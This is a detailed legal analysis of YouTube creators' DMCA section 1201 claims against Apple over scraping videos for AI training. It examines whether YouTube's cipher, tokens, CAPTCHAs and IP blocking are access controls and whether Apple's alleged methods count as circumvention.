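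In *Lasica v. AOL* (2015), a photographer accused AOL of copying a picture he had posted on Flickr under a licence that prohibited commercial use. A trial judge in Los Angeles wrote that a person who has lawful access to a work and then uses it in a prohibited way does not violate any part of section 1201. Apple quoted this as support. The creators replied that the order was tentative and concerned a section 1201(b) claim, and that the photographer had alleged only a licence, not that Flickr used any technological measure.

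*Lasica* is an easy case on either reading. A browser displays a photograph by downloading the image file, so the visitor has a copy before deciding whether to save it. A site that disables the "save image" command is restricting what visitors do with a photograph they already have.

The result changes if the site tries to keep out bots. Loeb & Loeb report that in Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity, the New York court held that CAPTCHAs and bot detection can be access controls even though human users can see the same material. Apple cited *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a 2022 case in which the Ninth Circuit said that scraping a public website is not like breaking and entering. But *hiQ* was about a computer-hacking statute, and in *VidAngel* the court refused to use cases on that statute to interpret the DMCA.

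Apple's objection is strongest for YouTube's CAPTCHAs. If any person in the world can open a page without meeting an obstacle, it seems strange to say that access to a photograph on it is controlled whenever the visitor is a machine. The creators' claim is stronger for the rolling cipher and the tokens, because they say that every playback depends on those measures, whoever is watching.

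## When a measure "effectively controls access"

Even if a court agrees that YouTube's measures restrict access and not just copying, the creators must still show that the measures control access "effectively". Section 1201 defines the phrase by how a measure operates, not by how hard it is to circumvent. Apple's second argument for dismissal was that none of YouTube's measures meets this definition, because the public can watch a video without doing anything to get past them.

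### The definition in section 1201(a)(3)(B)

The definition is a single sentence with four parts:

- **"in the ordinary course of its operation"**: The measure must control access when it is running normally. "Its" refers to the measure, not to the visitor, which matters when a measure leaves most visitors alone.
- **"requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment"**: Something has to happen before the work becomes available. A password is information, and decrypting a film is a process.
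- **"with the authority of the copyright owner"**: The Ninth Circuit takes this to mean that the owner, or someone acting with the owner's permission, put the measure in place.
- **"to gain access to the work"**: The information or process must stand between the person and a copyrighted work.

The words about authority could also describe how someone applies the information, as when a DVD player uses keys that the film studios have licensed. The creators' account satisfies both readings. They say they authorized YouTube to protect their videos, and YouTube's own player supplies whatever the servers require. Apple did not contest authority in its July motion.

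A weak measure can still meet the definition. Apple itself described the first DVD ruling, which the Second Circuit upheld in *Corley*, as depending on what the encryption did, not on how often it succeeded. If strength mattered, every successful circumvention would help prove that the measure was ineffective and therefore unprotected.

### Does the viewer have to do anything?

Apple argued that a measure controls access only if people cannot see the work without "some affirmative act such as entering a password". When a viewer clicks on a YouTube video, the player handles the rolling cipher and the tokens in the background and the video plays, so on Apple's reading the viewer gains access without any such act.

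Apple relied on a December 2025 ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The publisher Ziff Davis had alleged that OpenAI's web crawlers ignored its robots.txt files, which list the pages a website wants automated programs to leave alone. The New York court compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler only had to ignore the request to get the content.

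Apple concluded that an access control must make the user take a step. But the problem with robots.txt was that it did not block crawlers. A server sends the page whether or not the crawler has read the file, whereas the creators say that YouTube's servers refuse a request without a valid signature. Ted Entertainment added that the plaintiff in the OpenAI case had acknowledged that robots.txt files were only requests.

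The Ninth Circuit's decision in *MDY* is a more serious obstacle for Apple. Blizzard, the publisher of World of Warcraft, used a program called Warden to keep out players who had bots play for them. One part of Warden scanned the memory of a player's computer before letting it connect to Blizzard's servers, and refused the connection if it found a known bot. The other part ran periodically during play and threw the player out of the game if it found code associated with bots. MDY sold a bot called Glider and changed it to escape detection.

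Honest players did not have to type or click anything to pass Warden's checks, but the court held that both parts of Warden required a "process" and that it effectively controlled access to the live game. The creators relied on that holding and on Judge Birotte's August 2026 ruling in their suit against Snap, in which he said that section 1201(a) does not require a paywall, a password prompt or any other "affirmative user input".

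This part of Apple's argument is weak, and its own favourite example also counts against it. Apple offered the DVD as a model access control because nobody can see the film until the keys have been applied. But the DVD player applies them. The viewer only puts in the disc and presses play, much as a YouTube viewer does. Under the statute, the measure must require the application of information or a process, but the text does not specify that a person must apply it.

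### Measures that act only on suspicious traffic

Apple had a better argument about IP blocking and CAPTCHAs, which it called "Automation Detectors". Its lawyers said that an ordinary viewer starts with access, and that YouTube cuts it off only if it objects to what the viewer does next. They compared this to a lens that may stay transparent forever unless something darkens it.

They cited Marybeth Peters, the Register of Copyrights, who told Congress in 1997 that the words "ordinary course" exclude technologies that control access by accident or "only when used in an unusual way". Her statement helps Apple less than it first appears to, because she was talking about unusual uses of the technology rather than unusual visitors. YouTube is using a CAPTCHA for its intended purpose when it uses one to stop a bot.

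Another quotation comes from *Nimmer on Copyright*, the leading treatise, which says that the DMCA does not protect technologies "designed to discriminate between categories of users". Taken literally, this would exclude passwords, which discriminate between people who have them and people who don't, but everyone in the case agrees that a password can be an access control. The treatise must mean something narrower, perhaps that a site's owner cannot show a page to everyone and then claim to control access to it because the owner objects to a few visitors.

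Ted Entertainment compared these measures to a burglar alarm, which is working normally even if it makes no sound when the owner comes home. The comparison is fair as a reading of "its" in the statutory phrase "in the ordinary course of its operation", but an alarm that only makes a noise does not control access to a house. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Warden is a better precedent. MDY had argued that only the first scan could count as an access control, but the court held that a measure can both block initial access and revoke it after a later check. That answers Apple's point that the "Automation Detectors" only interrupt access someone already has.

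The court did not have to decide whether a check that most people never encounter would be enough by itself. It considered Warden's two parts together because they served the same purpose, and the first part scanned every player before they could connect. The creators try to close this gap by alleging that YouTube verifies the IP address behind every request before it serves any content. If so, the check applies to everyone, even though YouTube rarely refuses a request.

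#### The Ticketmaster cases

Trial courts in California have treated CAPTCHAs as access controls since at least 2007, when a Los Angeles judge ruled for Ticketmaster against RMG, which supplied software for buying tickets automatically. The judge found that a CAPTCHA fits the definition because it requires the application of information to gain access to the page. A court in Seeborg's district agreed in *Craigslist v. Naturemarket* in 2010, but in a default judgment, where nobody argued the other side.

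*Ticketmaster L.L.C. v. Prestige Entertainment Inc. et al* (Wright, 2018) concerned ticket resellers who allegedly used bots to buy 30 to 40 per cent of the seats at some performances of *Hamilton*. Ticketmaster estimated that the resellers created 9,047 dummy accounts and placed 313,528 orders between January 2015 and September 2016. They allegedly got past its CAPTCHA using "CAPTCHA farms", which solve the puzzles in bulk. The resellers argued that there was no copyrighted work behind the CAPTCHA. Wright replied that it controlled "non-human access" to the purchase and confirmation pages, and that Ticketmaster's copyright covered both.

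These cases show that a measure can control access even if it lets every human through. They offer less guidance on the ordinary course of operation. Purchasers had to solve Ticketmaster's puzzle to buy a ticket, as Wright describes it, while YouTube's puzzle appears only when traffic looks automated.

#### Blocked servers and IP rotation

Apple's closest case on IP blocking is *CouponCabin v. Savings.com*, which a federal judge in Indiana decided in 2016. CouponCabin ran a coupon website and noticed more and more of its content on competitors' sites. It hired a security company, which blocked traffic from the service providers that the scrapers seemed to be using most. The scrapers then moved to unblocked servers. The judge dismissed the section 1201(a) claim because anyone using an unblocked server could still access the site.

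That is close to what the creators say Apple did by rotating its IP addresses, which makes the case a problem for them. They replied that the measure in *CouponCabin* was "plainly ineffective", and that the judge did not say IP blocking could never qualify. But elsewhere in the same brief they quoted *MDY* for the rule that a measure need not be strong or circumvention-proof, so they can't easily distinguish the case by calling the measure weak. A better distinction is that CouponCabin blocked a fixed list of providers, while YouTube allegedly checks every address and keeps blocking new ones as people misuse them. In any event, the Indiana ruling does not bind Seeborg.

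In 2024, when the Copyright Office considered a proposed exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, it looked at ways researchers get around limits on their use of those systems. It thought such limits "do not effectively control access to a work" because they only require people to refrain from certain conduct, not to apply information or a process. It added that rotating IP addresses did not appear to circumvent an effective control.

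Apple quoted the first remark but left out the qualification that the office attached to the second, and the creators supplied that qualification in a footnote. The office relied on "the thin record before the Office", and it was deciding whether to recommend an exemption, not whether anyone had broken the law. Still, its reasoning rests on the statute's wording. A rate limit does not require visitors to provide anything, only to slow down.

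### The two decisions on Google's SearchGuard

In July 2026 two federal judges reached different results about SearchGuard, a system Google launched in January 2025 to keep automated programs off its search results pages. When a query comes from a source Google does not recognize, SearchGuard sends the browser a piece of code that requests information about the browser and its user. A person's browser responds without the person noticing, while programs sending queries in bulk usually cannot respond. SearchGuard therefore resembles YouTube's system much more closely than Ticketmaster's puzzle does.

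SerpApi, a company of about 42 people in Austin, Texas, sells search results that it collects automatically from Google. Google sued it in San Francisco's federal district, where Seeborg sits. Reddit sued SerpApi and Perplexity in New York because Reddit posts appear in Google's results.

| | *Google v. SerpApi* (20 July) | *Reddit v. SerpApi* (31 July) |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, California | Paul Engelmayer, New York |
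| **Copyrighted work** | Missing from many results pages | Plausible for at least some Reddit snippets |
| **Owner's authority** | No facts alleged | Plausible, from Reddit's agreements |
| **Outcome** | Dismissed, partly with leave to amend | Section 1201(a) claims proceed |

#### Google's claim

Section 1201 protects access only to copyrighted works, and this defeated part of Google's case. In its complaint, Google (2025) said that SearchGuard restricts access to its results pages "and the copyrighted content they contain". But it also described its results as compilations of publicly available information, often accompanied by a "Knowledge Panel", an information box that "may contain some copyrighted content". PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that Gonzalez Rogers took this as an admission that some pages contain no copyrighted content.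 She permanently dismissed the claims for those pages.

Pages with a copyrighted image in the panel raised the question of whether SearchGuard operated with the authority of the image's owner. Google had licences to display such images and argued that these implied permission to guard them. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google's DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi* (2026), the judge found that Google had alleged no facts suggesting SearchGuard had that authority. She allowed Google to amend this part of its claim.

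PPC Land's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* reports that Google filed an amended complaint on 10 August, the deadline. The complaint now names four sources of authority: an agreement with an unidentified "licensing partner", another with an unidentified "content provider", Google's deal with Reddit, and Google's privacy policy.

In its second motion to dismiss, SerpApi (2026) objected that Google had not shown the court the text of any of the three agreements. Google said the licensing partner required it to guard content against unauthorized access, but SerpApi replied that this could equally mean protecting Google's internal servers from hackers. Google also said the content provider had forbidden downloads. SerpApi answered that "an anti-download provision is not an anti-access provision", an argument Apple could also make. SerpApi added that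 Google's only examples of protected content were photographs of Babe Ruth and Willie Mays. The Ruth photograph dated from 1921 and was in the public domain.

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the amended complaint on 9 November. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that she rejected all four sources, though she accepted that an owner can give permission without a written contract. Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) notes that she did not rule the scraping lawful and gave Google until 30 November to amend again.

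#### Reddit's claim

Engelmayer rejected SerpApi and Perplexity's argument that SearchGuard cannot control access to content that any human visitor can see. As Loeb & Loeb summarize the ruling, he compared SearchGuard to facial-recognition technology that opens a front door for residents but not for other visitors. The content was not "freely readable", because SearchGuard distinguished between people and machines.

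Engelmayer also took a more generous view of authority, holding that a copyright owner need not approve the particular measure the defendant got past, as long as the owner has broadly authorized measures to control access. Reddit's users grant it rights through its user agreement, and its partnership with Google included requirements to protect the content from unauthorized access. He distinguished the California decision because Google had said only that it had licences, while Reddit described what its agreements required.

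#### How far the decisions conflict

The two July orders conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Gonzalez Rogers found that Google had not connected its bot check, SearchGuard, to copyrighted works or their owners, but she did not hold that a bot check can never be an access control. According to PPC Land, she also found that SearchGuard's purpose was to regulate automated access, not to protect copyrighted work. Apple could say the same of IP blocking, but the statutory definition depends on what a measure requires, not on why its owner installed it.

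By November the two judges differed more sharply. Both had considered Google's relationship with Reddit, but only Engelmayer thought it plausibly showed that copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard. The difference may partly reflect how the cases were pleaded. SerpApi complained that Google had not even paraphrased its own contract with Reddit, but had instead quoted Reddit's description of it from the New York lawsuit.

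Neither ground of the Google decision helps Apple much, because the creators own the videos and did not need anyone else's permission to have YouTube protect them. Apple filed its motion eight days after the July order and cited the decision only in a footnote about circumvention.

Engelmayer's decision is more useful to the creators, who quoted it at length, but it covers only part of their case. It supports treating bot detection as an access control when the system examines each query, but it doesn't show that YouTube's system works that way. Seeborg may find the decision persuasive, but he isn't bound by it because it is a New York trial court ruling on a motion to dismiss.

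### A second way in

Apple also relied on *Lexmark v. Static Control*, a 2004 Sixth Circuit decision. Lexmark put a chip in its toner cartridges that exchanged a code with the printer, and the printer would not print if the exchange failed. Static Control sold an imitation of the chip so that other companies could refill the cartridges and sell them for less. Lexmark said that the exchange controlled access to the Printer Engine Program, the copyrighted software that ran the printer.

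The court disagreed. The exchange stopped people from using the program to print, but anyone who bought the printer could read the program straight from its memory, with or without the code. The court held that a measure does not effectively control access if it "restricts one form of access but leaves another route wide open". It compared such a measure to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

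The Ninth Circuit quoted and applied *Lexmark*, an out-of-circuit precedent, in *MDY*. The court held that Warden did not control access to the game's code or to individual images and sounds, such as a monster's roar, because players could open those on their own computers without connecting to Blizzard's servers. Warden controlled access only to the live experience of the game world, which was available only through the servers.

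Seeborg has to follow that reasoning. If YouTube's servers send the file to anyone who requests it at the right address, as Apple contends, then the rolling cipher, like Lexmark's chip, does not effectively control access, and the creators lose on that measure. The creators deny that the file can be obtained this way, and at this stage the judge must accept their account.

Apple stated the rule more broadly than either decision does. It argued that a measure "must be the only gate", that the gate must start closed, and that every user must pass through it. Some of this language comes from cases on computer hacking, which the Ninth Circuit declined to use in *VidAngel*. Apple's rule would also deny protection to too many measures. A subscription site that lets search engines index its articles without a password has two gates, and it would be strange if that made it lawful for a reader to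 break the password.

In *Lexmark* and *MDY*, the people whom the measure supposedly kept out could still reach the same work by a route that nobody had tried to close. The printer's owner could read the memory in *Lexmark*, and the player could open the files in *MDY*. The scrapers in Reddit's case had no such route, because the way in that was open to human visitors was closed to them unless they pretended to be human.

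A route that exists only because someone has found a flaw is a different case. If yt-dlp can fetch a YouTube video by working out the cipher for itself, it has defeated the cipher rather than used a route that was left open. A flaw that needs no tool and no disguise would be a harder case, such as a server that fails to check signatures on some of its files. A court might treat that as a weak access control, which the law protects, or as no access control at all.

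*CouponCabin* is difficult to classify for this reason. The scrapers could be described as exploiting a flaw in the blocking system, or as using a public website from a server that the owner had never blocked. The second description probably explains the result better, and a defendant accused of rotating IP addresses will prefer it.

### YouTube's five measures under the definition

The table applies the definition to each measure as the creators describe it. Authority is the same for all five.

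| Measure | When it operates | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rolling cipher** | Every playback | A process: transforming the scrambled signature | Fails if the servers also accept requests without a valid signature |
| **Proof-of-origin tokens** | Requests for video data | Information: a valid token from YouTube's player | A missing token may only lower the video's quality |
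| **Short-lived links** | Every viewing session | Information: a current link tied to that session | YouTube gives a new link to anyone who opens the page |
| **CAPTCHA challenges** | When traffic looks automated | Information: the answer to the puzzle | Many viewers never see one |
| **IP blocking and rate limiting** | Address check on every request; blocks only after heavy use | Arguably nothing except an address in good standing | Another address may work |

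The rolling cipher is the creators' strongest measure. They plead, using the statute's phrase, that it operates "in the ordinary course" whenever anyone plays a video, and that the servers never deliver a file without a valid signature. If both allegations are true, the cipher meets each part of the definition without relying on the bot cases. Its main weakness is the factual dispute about how the servers respond.

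A token is plainly information, and an outsider has no ordinary way to make one. But if YouTube sends a lower-quality video to software without a token, as the creators may have meant in their first complaint, *Lexmark* becomes a problem for their claim. A lower-quality video of a golf lesson is still the same copyrighted work, so the token would control picture quality rather than access to the work.

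Short-lived links fit the words of the definition but do less to control access by themselves, because anyone who opens the page can get a new one at any time for free. The links help the creators' claim most when combined with the cipher and the tokens, which determine who can turn a link into a video.

CAPTCHAs have the strongest supporting case law of the measures at issue, but they fit the "ordinary course" requirement less well. Once a puzzle appears, it requires information, because no video plays until someone supplies the answer. The Ticketmaster and Reddit decisions favour the creators on this point. Apple replies that a measure most people never encounter does not ordinarily require anything of anyone, and no appeals court has squarely rejected that argument.

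IP blocking is the weakest of the five measures, and rate limiting is weaker still, because a slowed connection delivers the same video later. A block does deny access, but it requires only good behaviour from a visitor, which the Copyright Office thought was not enough, and *CouponCabin* went against a plaintiff on similar facts. Birotte accepted each of the measures pleaded in the Snap case, so IP blocking may well survive a motion to dismiss. At a later stage, the creators' best argument is that it forms part of a larger system, which is how the Ninth Circuit treated the two halves of Warden. YouTube checks the player before granting access, then watches for machines that gained access by posing as people.

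## What counts as circumvention

Apple's third argument for dismissal was that, whatever YouTube's measures control, the creators had not described Apple circumventing them. Section 1201(a)(3)(A) gives three ways to circumvent a measure:

- **"to descramble a scrambled work"**, as a viewer does who unscrambles a pay-television signal without subscribing
- **"to decrypt an encrypted work"**, as VidAngel did with its film discs
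- **"otherwise to avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair a technological measure"**

Each counts only if the person acts "without the authority of the copyright owner".

Ted Entertainment told Judge Seeborg that defeating the rolling cipher fits the first two items in the definition. That is doubtful, because both concern a scrambled or encrypted *work*, and the cipher scrambles part of a file's address, not the video stored there. The claim depends mostly on the verbs "avoid" and "bypass" in the third item.

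### Does circumvention need an attack on the measure?

Apple argued that "avoid" and "bypass" cover only an affirmative act similar to descrambling or decrypting. It relied on the canon that a word takes its meaning from the words around it, which the Supreme Court used in 2015 to hold that a fish was not a "tangible object" under a law about destroying records. Apple also pointed out that section 1201(b) has its own definition of circumvention, which uses the same five verbs but leaves out descrambling and decrypting. It argued that Congress must have included those examples in section 1201(a) to narrow the verbs that follow.

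On this reading, a person circumvents a measure only by doing something to it, so someone who ignores the measure or never encounters it has not circumvented it. Apple quoted a New York trial court's statement that a defendant circumvents only by an action that "disables or voids the measure".

The creators give the verbs their ordinary meaning, so a person can "avoid" or "bypass" a measure without disabling it. This reading fits the text better. "Remove", "deactivate" and "impair" already cover disabling a measure, so "avoid" and "bypass" would add almost nothing if they meant the same.

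The comparison with section 1201(b) doesn't help Apple much either. That definition ends with the words "or otherwise impairing a technological measure", which suggests that avoiding and bypassing are kinds of impairing. Section 1201(a) lists "impair" as a separate item at the end. If the difference matters, it makes the verbs in section 1201(a) broader.

Apple is right that the verbs need some limit. Otherwise, a person who reached a video by an open route would be "avoiding" every lock on every other route. Apple's best authority is *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025), which held that the publisher Ziff Davis had at most accused OpenAI, through its web crawlers, of disregarding the instructions in Ziff Davis's robots.txt files, and that this is not circumvention. But the requirement that a measure "effectively controls access" already deals with most such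 cases, because a measure usually fails that test if there is an open route to the work. A court then doesn't need to decide what "avoid" means.

The creators mostly argued that they had met the affirmative-act requirement, rather than contesting it. Their amended complaint calls changing IP addresses "an affirmative technological act" and not "passive disregard". If Apple did what they allege, its software did take affirmative steps. It is harder to say whether software circumvents an access control when it gets in by giving YouTube's servers exactly what they require.

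### Using a key that works

Apple said that, by the creators' own account, it had used "valid" links, "valid" file requests and tokens that YouTube had generated. It relied on trial court decisions holding that using a genuine credential without permission is not circumvention.

The line begins with *I.M.S. v. Berkshire*, a 2004 case in New York. Berkshire got into a competitor's website with a password that the competitor had issued to somebody else. The court dismissed the section 1201(a) claim because Berkshire had bypassed permission to go through the technological measure, not the measure itself. (Ted Entertainment's brief describes the password as coming from the plaintiff, which is true only in the sense that the plaintiff had issued it.)

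*DISH v. World Cable*, decided in New York in 2012, extended the idea to people who obtain access by deception. The court compared them to someone who lies to get a door opened and then copies the books inside. It held that such deception may break other laws but does not violate the DMCA. Apple's quotation about disabling or voiding a measure comes from the same decision.

The third case, *Adobe v. A&S Electronics* (2015), comes from Seeborg's district. Adobe accused a seller of distributing genuine serial keys for its software without authorization. Judge Armstrong dismissed the circumvention claim and did not let Adobe amend it, because using a genuine key is not circumvention and an amendment could not change that.

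A Georgia court explained this reasoning most clearly in 2011. A stranger who uses a homeowner's lost key has no right to be in the house, but has not circumvented the lock, because the key worked it as its maker intended. Nimmer takes the same view of passwords in his treatise, even if the site's owner wanted to keep the person using one out.

#### The view on the other side

Apple called the contrary view "a distinct minority", but it has some support in Seeborg's district. In *321 Studios*, the case about DVD-copying software, the company argued that its program used the same keys as any DVD player. The judge held that the program still avoided and bypassed the encryption, because 321 had no authority to use those keys. In 2010, another judge in the district followed that reasoning in *Actuate v. IBM*, a dispute over passwords for business software, and declined to follow *I.M.S.* Armstrong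 rejected the minority view in *Adobe* five years later. None of these rulings binds Seeborg.

The argument for the minority view starts from decryption, which the statute itself gives as an example of circumvention. Decrypting a film requires the right key or something that does the same job. If using a working key were never circumvention, decryption would never be circumvention either, which would contradict the statute. Decryption is unlawful because it is done without authority.

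But the minority view goes too far if it covers every borrowed password. A teenager who logs in with his father's password would then be violating a federal copyright statute, and so would anyone who shares an account against the site's rules. Such a person enters the password the site requires, so it is hard to find a *technological* measure that they have bypassed.

A workable approach is to distinguish a credential that the owner issued to some user from one that a person extracts from an authorized device or works out independently. *I.M.S.* and *Adobe* concern issued credentials, whereas the studios never issue DVD keys to the public. In *VidAngel*, which does bind Seeborg, the Ninth Circuit said that buyers have permission to watch their discs only on a player licensed to decrypt them. In this part of the argument, neither side cites a Ninth Circuit decision about a borrowed password.

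The creators also quoted Judge Saylor's August 2026 ruling against Suno, which said that whether a user "has permission to use the authorized process" is not the subject of section 1201(a)(1). They used the quote to argue that valid credentials don't settle whether circumvention occurred. On its own, the sentence could equally support Apple, because it suggests that using the authorized process without permission falls outside the section.

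### The four acts

The creators accuse Apple of getting past the measures in several ways, and the key cases apply differently to each.

#### Descrambling a file address

Ted Entertainment alleges that YouTube never gave Apple a working address, so Apple used yt-dlp or a similar program to produce one. It called this "reverse-engineering the lock to forge a key", which is the closest analogy.

Apple answered that the complaint calls the resulting requests "valid". But that means only that the servers accept them, just as a lock can open to a forged key. It doesn't mean that the access was authorized.

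Apple has a better reply that its motion did not make. Programs like yt-dlp generally fetch YouTube's own player code and run the part that unscrambles the signature. YouTube sends that code to every visitor, so Apple could argue that it used a key YouTube gives to everyone. The obstacle to this argument is *VidAngel*, under which people who bought DVDs were not entitled to decrypt them some other way, even though millions of homes had DVD players containing working keys.

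If Apple unscrambled the address, it probably circumvented the cipher under either side's reading of the verbs in section 1201's definition of circumvention. Unscrambling an address is not the same as descrambling a work, but the two acts are very similar.

#### Requesting fresh links

YouTube's temporary links expire, and the creators say Apple kept scraping by "regenerating valid links". If YouTube issues a new link to anyone who requests one, requesting one is arguably not circumvention.

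Apple's strongest argument is about the links' expiry dates, which anyone can renew. The creators say that Apple produced the links outside the authorized player by copying or extracting the information that the player generates. That may well be circumvention, but Apple would have circumvented the cipher or the tokens, so the expiry dates add little to the claim.

#### Reusing tokens outside the player

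The creators allege that Apple "extracted, replicated, spoofed, or reused" YouTube's proof-of-origin tokens. Those verbs cover both forging a token and reusing a real one, which looks more like borrowing a key. Apple stressed that the creators describe the reused tokens as ones YouTube's system had generated.

The creators argued that *Adobe* was different because the seller there passed on unmodified keys that Adobe had made for users, while YouTube never gave Apple a token. That difference isn't quite enough, because I.M.S. didn't give Berkshire a password either.

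A better distinction is what the credential is meant to show. A password shows only that the person entering it knows it, and Berkshire did know the password it used. A token is supposed to show that a request comes from YouTube's player. Other software that presents the token therefore misrepresents the source of the request, even if the token is genuine.

Apple weakened its own position on this point when it tried to distinguish Gonzalez Rogers's July remark that misrepresenting a browser's identity may be circumvention. Apple noted that SerpApi had allegedly given its browsers an authorization that a different browser had obtained, which is very close to what the creators say Apple did with tokens.

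#### Changing IP addresses after a block

The creators wrote that changing IP addresses is like "returning to a checkpoint in a fresh disguise bearing new credentials" after the guards have turned someone away. Apple used the same comparison to argue that it had come back, presented itself like any other user and been let in, so that it "did not appear as an authorized user; it *was* an authorized user".

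*World Cable* supports Apple, since the court there did not treat deception as circumvention. Switching IP addresses also involves little deception, because the new address belongs to the machine using it and YouTube does not ask visitors to confirm that they have never been blocked.

*MDY* supports the opposite conclusion, and it comes from the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Seeborg. The bot in that case avoided detection by Blizzard's Warden program without breaking it, and the court treated this as circumvention. The creators relied heavily on *MDY* to argue that YouTube's measures are access controls, but did not cite it when they answered Apple on circumvention, where it may be more useful to them than *VidAngel*. Engelmayer's ruling for Reddit also helps them, because the tool in that case allegedly used proxies and fake browser identities, according to Loeb & Loeb.

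The order of events matters too. If YouTube blocked an address and Apple's software then switched to another, Apple avoided the block in the ordinary sense of the word. If Apple instead spread its requests across enough addresses from the start that none ever reached the limit, YouTube never turned it away. The creators would say Apple avoided the block in advance, and they make the same argument about CAPTCHAs that never appeared. Apple would say it obeyed the limit by staying under it. The second scenario is harder for the creators because the checkpoint comparison works only if somebody was refused.

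### "Without the authority of the copyright owner"

None of this is circumvention if the copyright owner allowed it. Apple noted that the creators had added no protections of their own. The creators rely on YouTube's protections, and say in paragraph 10 of the amended complaint that by uploading a video they were "authoriz[ing] and instruct[ing]" YouTube to protect it.

That allegation explains why YouTube's measures count as the owners' measures. It does not by itself show that Apple lacked permission to get past them. For that, the creators rely on YouTube's terms of service, which do two things as the complaint quotes them:

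- **They permit viewing on YouTube.** An uploader gives other users a licence to access the video through YouTube's service. The licence does not extend to using the video "independent of the Service".
- **They forbid most other things.** A user may not access, reproduce, download or distribute any content unless the service expressly authorizes it, or YouTube "and, if applicable, the respective rights holders" agree in writing beforehand.

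Apple argued that these terms defeat the claim because they require every uploader to license every user to access the video. Apple said that it was a user and therefore had the owner's authority to access the creators' work. It argued that, at most, it lacked permission to *use* the videos afterwards, and the creators had not sued over use. Apple also argued that access is "notably absent" from the things the terms prohibit.

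That last point is wrong on the wording the creators quote, which lists "access" first among the prohibited acts. The larger argument leaves out the end of the licence, which permits access to a video only *through YouTube's service*. VidAngel also had permission to watch the films it bought, but that did not give it authority to decrypt the discs.

The garage door case shows why YouTube's written terms help the creators. Chamberlain had never told its customers that they could use only its own remote controls, and the Federal Circuit concluded that they were free to use another company's. A court may infer permission from an owner's silence, but YouTube's terms leave much less room for that inference.

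The creators also do not have to show that Apple accepted the terms, because they are not suing for breach of contract. The terms matter because they record what the owners allowed, and an owner can withhold permission from someone who has never read them.

#### What the terms cannot do

YouTube's terms of service are not a technological measure, so breaking them is not circumvention. If a company opened YouTube in a thousand ordinary browsers, played golf lessons through the real player and recorded the screens, it would probably break the terms' ban on reproducing content without circumventing the cipher or the tokens. Whether it circumvented anything else would depend on how it kept YouTube from detecting the thousand browsers.

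A creator's claim therefore requires both that the defendant got past a measure and that it lacked permission to do so. According to Sostav.ru's summary of the October ruling, Seeborg observed that getting videos by other routes may violate both YouTube's technical restrictions and its terms of use. Only violating the technical restrictions could make Apple liable under section 1201(a).

This separation also limits YouTube's power over its users. The company can change its terms to forbid almost anything, but a new prohibition does not create a section 1201(a) claim unless some technology enforces it.

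### Questions of law and questions of evidence

| Question | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Do "avoid" and "bypass" require an act that disables the measure? | Law |
| Is it circumvention to use a genuine credential without permission? | Law, on which trial courts disagree |
| Does the licence to watch through YouTube cover other software? | Mostly law: the wording of the terms in force when Apple got the videos |
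| Did Apple's software unscramble file addresses? | Evidence: its download code |
| Did Apple invent tokens, or copy real ones? | Evidence: its code and stored requests |
| Did YouTube block any of Apple's addresses before it switched? | Evidence: Apple's records, and Google's if they survive |

A judge can answer the legal questions at any stage, but how much the answers matter may depend on what Apple's code did. If the code unscrambled addresses, the argument over borrowed passwords becomes much less important. If it used only real tokens, renewed links and a large supply of IP addresses, that argument could decide the case.

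The creators told Seeborg that the nature of Apple's acts was a factual question "at a minimum", and they need only one act that qualifies as circumvention. In their suit against ByteDance, a California judge found it plausible that the company had circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections, in Law360's words, so the case continued. At trial, the creators will have to identify a particular measure and show what Apple's software did to get past it.

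## Injury, damages and other remedies

The creators must prove that Apple circumvented an access control and that the circumvention injured them. Section 1203 lets "any person injured by a violation" of section 1201 sue, so the violation must have caused the injury.

The Constitution adds a similar requirement, called standing. A plaintiff in federal court must have a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that a court could remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot remove this requirement by passing a law that lets people sue. The harm does not have to be financial, but an intangible harm must closely resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognized.

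Apple did not contest injury in its July motion, but it can still do so, because standing concerns the court's power to hear the case and a defendant cannot waive the requirement.

### The harms the creators claim

In the April complaint, Ted Entertainment and the other plaintiffs said they earn money from their videos through viewership, advertising, sponsorships and licensing. They alleged three main harms:

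- **Lost licence fees.** Apple took footage that it could have paid for, and this held back an emerging market in video for AI training.
- **Lost control.** The creators could not decide which products their work would help to build.
- **Lower market value.** Their videos are worth less now that Apple has taken them without paying.

The plaintiffs also claimed the cost of removing "infringing content" and preventing its further distribution. This claim fits the case poorly, since they do not accuse Apple of distributing their videos. In their August brief, they also relied on lost advertising money and view counts.

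The creators gave a fuller list of injuries in their suit against ByteDance. In March 2026, ByteDance's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Complaint* (2026) argued that they had alleged no lost revenue or other concrete harm. Two weeks later, they amended their complaint to allege six injuries. Four are losses that depend on views: advertising revenue, YouTube Premium revenue, progress towards YouTube's Partner Program (which lets channels earn money), and promotion by YouTube's algorithm. The other two are market harm and loss of control.

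### ByteDance's challenge

In August, ByteDance's *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2026) challenged all six. ByteDance argued that a program that downloads a video deprives the creator of a view only if somebody would otherwise have watched it. It said it was implausible that it would have played more than 100 million clips through YouTube's player instead. It also argued that the creators had not shown market harm because they had identified no comparable licence, price or negotiation. It treated loss of control as a restatement of the same licensing complaint.

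ByteDance argued more broadly that any harm came from copying and training, not from circumvention. The creators answered that ByteDance could not have copied the videos without first circumventing YouTube's measures.

ByteDance had the better argument about views. The creators' licensing theory is stronger than their theory about views, because a company that needs footage and cannot take it may have to pay for it. Loss of control may be the simplest basis for standing, since courts have compared circumvention to trespass, and a landowner can traditionally sue a trespasser who has done no damage.

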